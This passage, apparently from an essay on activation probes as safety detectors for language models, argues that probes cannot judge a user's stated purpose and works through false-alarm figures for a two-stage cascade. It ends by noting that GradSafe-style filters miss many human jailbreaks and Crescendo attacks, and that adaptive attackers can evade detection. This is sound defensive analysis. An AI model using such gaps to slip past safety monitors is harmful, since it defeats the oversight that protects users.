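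The last control in the table isolates the purpose a user states, which may differ from their real purpose. A nurse and an attacker can send identical messages, which produce identical activations, so no probe can distinguish the two users based on the conversation alone. Schwarz suggests that safety systems make this distinction using verified information about the user's role and authorisation.

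### A risk detector as a first filter

Defenders can reply that a probe doesn't need to judge purpose when it is the first stage of a cascade, which is how Cunningham and colleagues and Google's researchers tested theirs. Sadhu and colleagues likewise recommend their probe for monitoring and for choosing cases for further review, not for enforcing rules.

Suppose 100,000 conversations include 100 attacks and 1,900 legitimate expert conversations about dangerous subjects. A probe flags 95% of the attacks, 90% of the expert conversations, and 1% of everything else. If every flag led to a block, the probe would block 2,690 harmless conversations, including most of the expert ones. If the probe were only a first filter, it would send 2.8% of all conversations to a second stage. If that stage clears 95% of the false alarms, as in the earlier example, about 135 remain. If it also responds mainly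 to the subject, and clears only half of the expert conversations but 95% of the other false alarms, about 900 remain. The comparison between one-token answers and step-by-step reasoning suggests that using more computation on the flagged cases can help, at least for explicit rules.

This reply addresses false alarms but not missed attacks. If GradSafe's single-message version were the first filter and sent 10% of real harmless conversations to the second stage, it would miss about half of the human jailbreaks, and the second stage would never check them. It would probably miss more of the Crescendo attacks, which it ranked no better than chance. Attackers who adapt to a detector can further reduce the share of attacks it catches.
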